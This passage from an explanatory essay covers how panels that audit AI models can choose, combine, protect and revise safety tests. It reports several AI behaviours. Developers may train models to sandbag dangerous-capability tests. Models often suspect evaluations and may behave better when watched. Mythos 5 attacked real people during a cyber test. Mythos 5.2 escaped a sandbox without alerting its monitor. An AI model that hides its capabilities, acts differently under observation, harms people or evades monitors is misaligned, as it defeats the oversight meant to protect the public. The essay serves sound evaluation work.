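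Only a law could give evaluators access that a developer can't withdraw. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, if a certificate from a friendly auditor counted as a defence in court, a company could buy legal protection without making its model safer.

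## Checking the choice and revising it

The panel now has a suite, a rule for combining the results, a set of thresholds and some reviewers. Each depends on judgments that could reasonably have been different, so the panel should find out how much those judgments affect the verdicts before relying on the suite.

### Testing the suite before using it

The panel can run this audit on a model that is already on the market, so that nobody has a new release at stake. It works out the suite's verdict on that model, then makes one change at a time and records whether the verdict changes:

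1. Drop each test in turn.
2. Double the weight of each test in turn.
3. Raise and lower the threshold by at least the margin of error.
4. Remove each stakeholder group in turn, or add a missing one, and choose the tests again.

Suppose the twelve-member panel that funded five tests by equal shares uses a plain average and a pass mark of 80. The last model scored 88 on loss of control, 84 on cyber, 82 on fraud, 77 on multilingual safety and 74 on child safety. The developer also ran the automated AI research test, which isn't in the suite, and the model scored 90.

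| Change | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | Pass |
| Drop loss of control | 79.3 | Fail |
| Drop any other test | 80.3 to 82.8 | Pass |
| Double the weight of child safety | 79.8 | Fail |
| Double the weight of any other test | 80.3 to 82.2 | Pass |
| Raise the pass mark to 82 | 81.0 | Fail |
| Lower the pass mark to 78 | 81.0 | Pass |
| Remove the language representatives | 83.6 | Pass |
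| Remove the consumer advocates | 84.8 | Pass |
| Remove the security specialists | 77.7 | Fail |

Removing a group changes the suite because the remaining members get a larger share of the budget. Without the language representatives, for example, the specialists have enough budget for the automated AI research test, which replaces the multilingual one.

Four of the fifteen changes turn the pass into a fail. They don't all matter equally, since nobody would seriously propose a panel without security specialists. But a pass that becomes a fail when the mark moves by two points is weak if the tests are only accurate to within two or three points.

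The panel can also miss problems if it changes one thing at a time. The model still passes if the panel only drops the cyber test, or only counts child safety one and a half times as much as the other tests. If the panel does both, the average falls to 79.6 and the model fails.

The panel should also audit the combining rule. If the model had to score 80 on every test, it would fail with or without any of the changes in the table.

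If the audit shows that verdicts near the mark are fragile, the panel should treat a new model's result in that range as undecided. It would then look for the cause, which here is mostly the 74 on child safety. The testers could read the conversations from that test and repeat it a number of times fixed in advance. Meanwhile, the developer could release the model to adults only. For a hazard like biological weapons, where one mistake could be irreversible, a fragile pass should delay the release until there is better evidence. The panel shouldn't adjust the weights until the verdict looks stable, because that would amount to choosing the verdict.

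### Controlling the agenda

Whoever sets the ballot and the order of the votes can often control the result without casting a vote. In the first section's example, 23 voters preferred test A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the chair holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining test. The chair can then get any of the three tests by choosing the order. If A faces B first, C wins in the end. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

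Another method is to add a test that measures almost nothing new. Suppose a model scores 90 on a fraud test and 50 on a child safety test. Its average is 70, below the pass mark of 75. The developer then suggests a second, very similar fraud test, and the model scores 90 on that too. The average rises to 76.7 and the model passes, although it's no safer.

| Rule, with a mark of 75 | Scores 90 and 50 | Scores 90, 90 and 50 |
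|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Fail (70) | Pass (76.7) |
| Median | Fail (70) | Pass (90) |
| Pass more than half of the tests | Fail | Pass |
| Average within each hazard, then across hazards | Fail (70) | Fail (70) |
| Pass every test | Fail | Fail |

Only the last two rules are unaffected by the duplicate. But an all-must-pass rule has the opposite weakness, because someone who wanted to stop a release could add tests in the hope that one would raise a false alarm.

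Averaging within hazards works well when it's clear which tests belong together, but a test of phishing emails is partly about fraud and partly about cyberattacks. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) replaces sharp categories with a measure of distance between tests, and similar tests, which are close together, share some of their weight. Adding a near-copy of a test then changes the weights of nearby tests but barely affects distant ones.

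Giving a cluster of near-copies exactly the weight of a single test can lead to unequal weights for nearly identical tests. Suppose a child safety test is far from a tight cluster of three fraud tests, so the cluster gets half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies within the cluster and get an eighth each, while the third gets a quarter. The third then has twice the weight of each of the others, even though all three are nearly identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the exact requirement and ask that similar tests get similar weights.

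The method also requires the user to decide how similar any two tests are. A developer could argue that its second fraud test is quite different from the first, so the panel should settle how to measure similarity before anyone proposes extra tests.

Duplicates can also distort the earlier vote, in which people choose the tests. Suppose three people prefer test A to test B and two prefer B to A. Under the Borda count, A wins by three points to two. If someone adds a near-copy of B to the ballot and everyone ranks it just below B, B wins by seven points to six. Ranked pairs still chooses A, because A beats both B and the copy by three votes to two. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes this property of ranked pairs for near-copies of AI agents, and it applies equally to tests on a ballot.

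### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

Panel members can also try to get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this can sometimes work whenever voters rank three or more options, any of which could win, and the rule picks one winner without using chance. The only exceptions are rules under which the same voter always gets his or her way.

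For example, C beat B by 25 points to 24 when the 23 voters used the Borda count. If one of the nine voters who like B best had moved C from second place to last, B and C would have tied. If two had done it, B would have won.

The theorem is about picking one winner from rankings, so it doesn't directly cover a panel that chooses several tests with approval ballots. But Dominik Peters proved in 2018 that no rule for that case can both guarantee even a weak form of proportionality and rule out tactical voting. With four equal places, proportional approval voting gave the six specialists two of their four tests, chosen by a tie-break. A specialist who cares most about biology could guarantee it a place by approving only that test, because suites with biology would then score up to 14.5 and those without it at most 13.5. If every specialist approved only their favourite test, the ballots would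 no longer show how much support each test had.

It would be a mistake to conclude that voting on tests is pointless, or that one person might as well decide. The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, which may be rare or hard to recognise. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options. It also doesn't apply to thresholds when members' preferences are single-peaked, which is why the median works there. (Arrow's theorem, from the section on combining results, is about a different problem, getting a consistent ranking from honest voters.)

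Still, a panel of twelve has more reason to worry about strategic voting than a city of 100,000 voters, because its members know one another's views and one ballot can change the outcome. Collecting the ballots at the same time would help. So would asking members to explain publicly why they want a test, since a member who then left that test off her ballot would be expected to explain why.

### Training towards the gate

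When the tests are treated as voters, a score from a model trained on the test is the equivalent of a dishonest ballot. A model's answers to a set of 200 scam requests normally indicate how it handles thousands of similar requests, but once a developer trains the model on those 200, its answers may reveal little about any others. The model might refuse 99% of the requests in the test and only 80% of new ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it.

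In the study mentioned in the first section, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place, for each model on two leaderboards. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule for ranking models | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
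| Majority in head-to-head comparisons | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average is easy to rig because a developer can make large gains on a few tests with the most room for improvement. A win rate counts only how many other models a model beats on each test, so a huge gain on one test can't make up for ordinary results elsewhere. Under the win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on can be extremely hard in theory, but standard software found it for every model studied, so a developer probably wouldn't have much trouble finding it.

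These medians overstate the difficulty of rigging for models near the top, which matter most and need less help. On MMLU, about 14% of the models could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer if the leaderboard used averages, compared with 5% if it used win rates. However, Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a test produces a perfect score and doesn't hurt performance elsewhere, which makes rigging look easier than it is.

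Win rates have a drawback too, because they depend on which models are compared. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project behind the MMLU results, used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

The study is about leaderboards, but the same arithmetic applies to a gate with fixed pass marks. Suppose a model scores 70 on each of ten tests, the pass mark is 80, and training on a test raises its score to 100. The developer needs to train on only four tests under an averaging rule, which brings the average to 82, but on all ten if the model must pass every test. If the model had failed only one test, training on that one would be enough under either rule.

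On tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a developer that wants fewer restrictions benefits from a low score, which is probably easier to arrange than a high one. The developer could train the model to refuse the test questions or answer them badly while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge in place. Testing a version without safeguards helps with refusals but doesn't reveal whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

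The best check is to write new questions after training has finished and compare the model's results on the new and old questions. A large gap is a good reason to retire the old questions and investigate.

### Secret questions and worn-out tests

Secret questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for flaws, as with the NSA's benchmark. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

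Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues instead for consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worries that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. Public benchmarks would let more people check them, but publishing questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and any public question can end up in a model's training data.

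The panel can publish the hazard categories, the scoring rules, the thresholds, the error rates and some sample questions, and keep the live questions secret. A few independent reviewers should see the live questions. The panel can publish questions after retiring them, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

Keeping a test's questions private may also do less than people hope to keep the test useful. A test is saturated when the best models all score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. Keeping questions private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks that experts put together lasted longer.

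Their measure of saturation is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best model divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. A value near 1 means the gap could easily be noise. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the uncertainty as if each benchmark had the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 95% on 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 92%. Counting the 400 questions as 20 gives 0.86, which they class as high saturation, whereas counting all 400 would give 0.05, which is low.

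Akhtar and colleagues did the sort of audit this section recommends and tried both settings. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five, although most moved only to a neighbouring class. So the ranking is fairly solid, but the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends a lot on a technical choice.

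A saturated test can still be useful as a gate. If every recent model refuses all 500 requests for help with a bomb, the test is useless for ranking those models, but it would still detect a new model that refused fewer requests. The panel should keep the test if it costs little to run. A saturated test of dangerous *capability* is a bigger problem, because once models reach the maximum score, the test can't measure how much more they can do. The panel then needs a harder test, and until it has one, it shouldn't treat the old result as reassuring.

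### Models that suspect a test

A test of behaviour is also less reliable if the model knows it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models now very often suspect that they are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

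A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it otherwise would. But if suspicion does change behaviour, the effect on a gate could be very large. For example, a model might misbehave in 40% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 2.6% of them, and the model will pass a gate that allows up to 5%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave there about 36% of the time.

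Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because a panel needs to know the effect more than the frequency. Testers could estimate the effect by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal it is a test.

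Until somebody measures this well, bad behaviour in a test should count for more than good behaviour. AISI's researchers came to a similar view after an incident in July, when Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the scope of a cyber test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

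Good behaviour needs support from other evidence, such as monitoring after release, but monitoring also has limits. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the model still refused to try in 64% of runs.

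### Rules for changing the suite

A suite that never changes will wear out, but one that a developer can change at any time isn't much of a gate. Companies have already added and removed hazard categories several times, sometimes without explaining why. Five rules would let a panel keep its suite up to date without giving anyone an easy way to rig it:

1. Review the suite on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, whether or not anyone has complained.
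2. Make changes before anyone knows the results they will affect. If testers discover a new danger halfway through, the panel may add a test for that model, but it may not remove one or lower a standard.
3. Publish every change with its reasons and the votes, and show how it would have altered the verdicts on the last few models.
4. Let outsiders propose a hazard category, and answer each serious proposal in writing within a set time.
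5. Hold an extra review after a serious incident, or after a near miss that the suite should have caught.

The second rule is the most important. A company in a hurry will also find it the most annoying, because some tests turn out to be broken after the results are in. The panel can then repair the test and rerun it, with someone who hasn't seen the first results deciding what counts as a repair.

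Under the fourth rule, the director of the teenage crisis line could propose a category for long conversations about suicide, bringing anonymised cases and perhaps a draft test. The panel could refuse, but it would have to say whether it thought the harm too small, the test too weak or the cost too high. She could then come back with better evidence on that point.

AISI followed something like the fifth rule after the July incident. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. It was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI lost some weeks of its most important work to the pause, which is one reason to agree on triggers beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to carry on.

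Aviation has had such rules for decades. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, while a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes. The board can't force a change, but the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends it, and give reasons if it refuses.

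The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, led to a revision of this kind. Boeing had tested in simulators how pilots would react if the plane's automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down. The plane passed, but the tests left out the other alarms that would go off at the same time, and the pilots on the two flights didn't react as Boeing had assumed. In September 2019, after examining how Boeing had designed the tests, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that regulators change how manufacturers make and check such assumptions.

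AI developers have no comparable duty to reply, and the Belfer Center study in the previous section found no documented public response to most of the serious findings it examined. A 90-day deadline would be easy to copy, but harm from AI can be harder to notice and trace than a plane crash. Thousands of small frauds, for example, may never lead anyone back to a particular model. Nor can anyone recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, the way regulators can ground a plane.

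### Safety cases that outsiders can check

Crash investigators also know exactly which aircraft they are examining and usually have its flight recorder, while people who review AI tests often lack both kinds of information. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Users also cannot confirm that the model on a website is the one the testers examined.

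In August Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a way to check this. The proposal is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, sets out three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash with each version of the model. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The developer also runs the model in a way that always gives the same answer to the same input, so that others can repeat a test.
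2. The tests run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. It keeps a complete record that nobody can alter later.
3. The developer deposits an exact copy of the model in escrow, to become public on terms fixed in advance, such as when public models already exceed it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the records.

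Before the copy becomes public, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model.

This would prevent a developer from quietly testing one model and selling another. It would also let a panel keep its questions secret for now and still face public scrutiny later. The main weakness is that the full check might come years after release, too late to protect anyone from that model. Still, a developer that expects the check has a reason to be honest from the start.

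The hash would have to cover the safeguards as well as the model, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The developer would also have to register each test before running it. Otherwise it could run the test privately beforehand and record only the run that went well.
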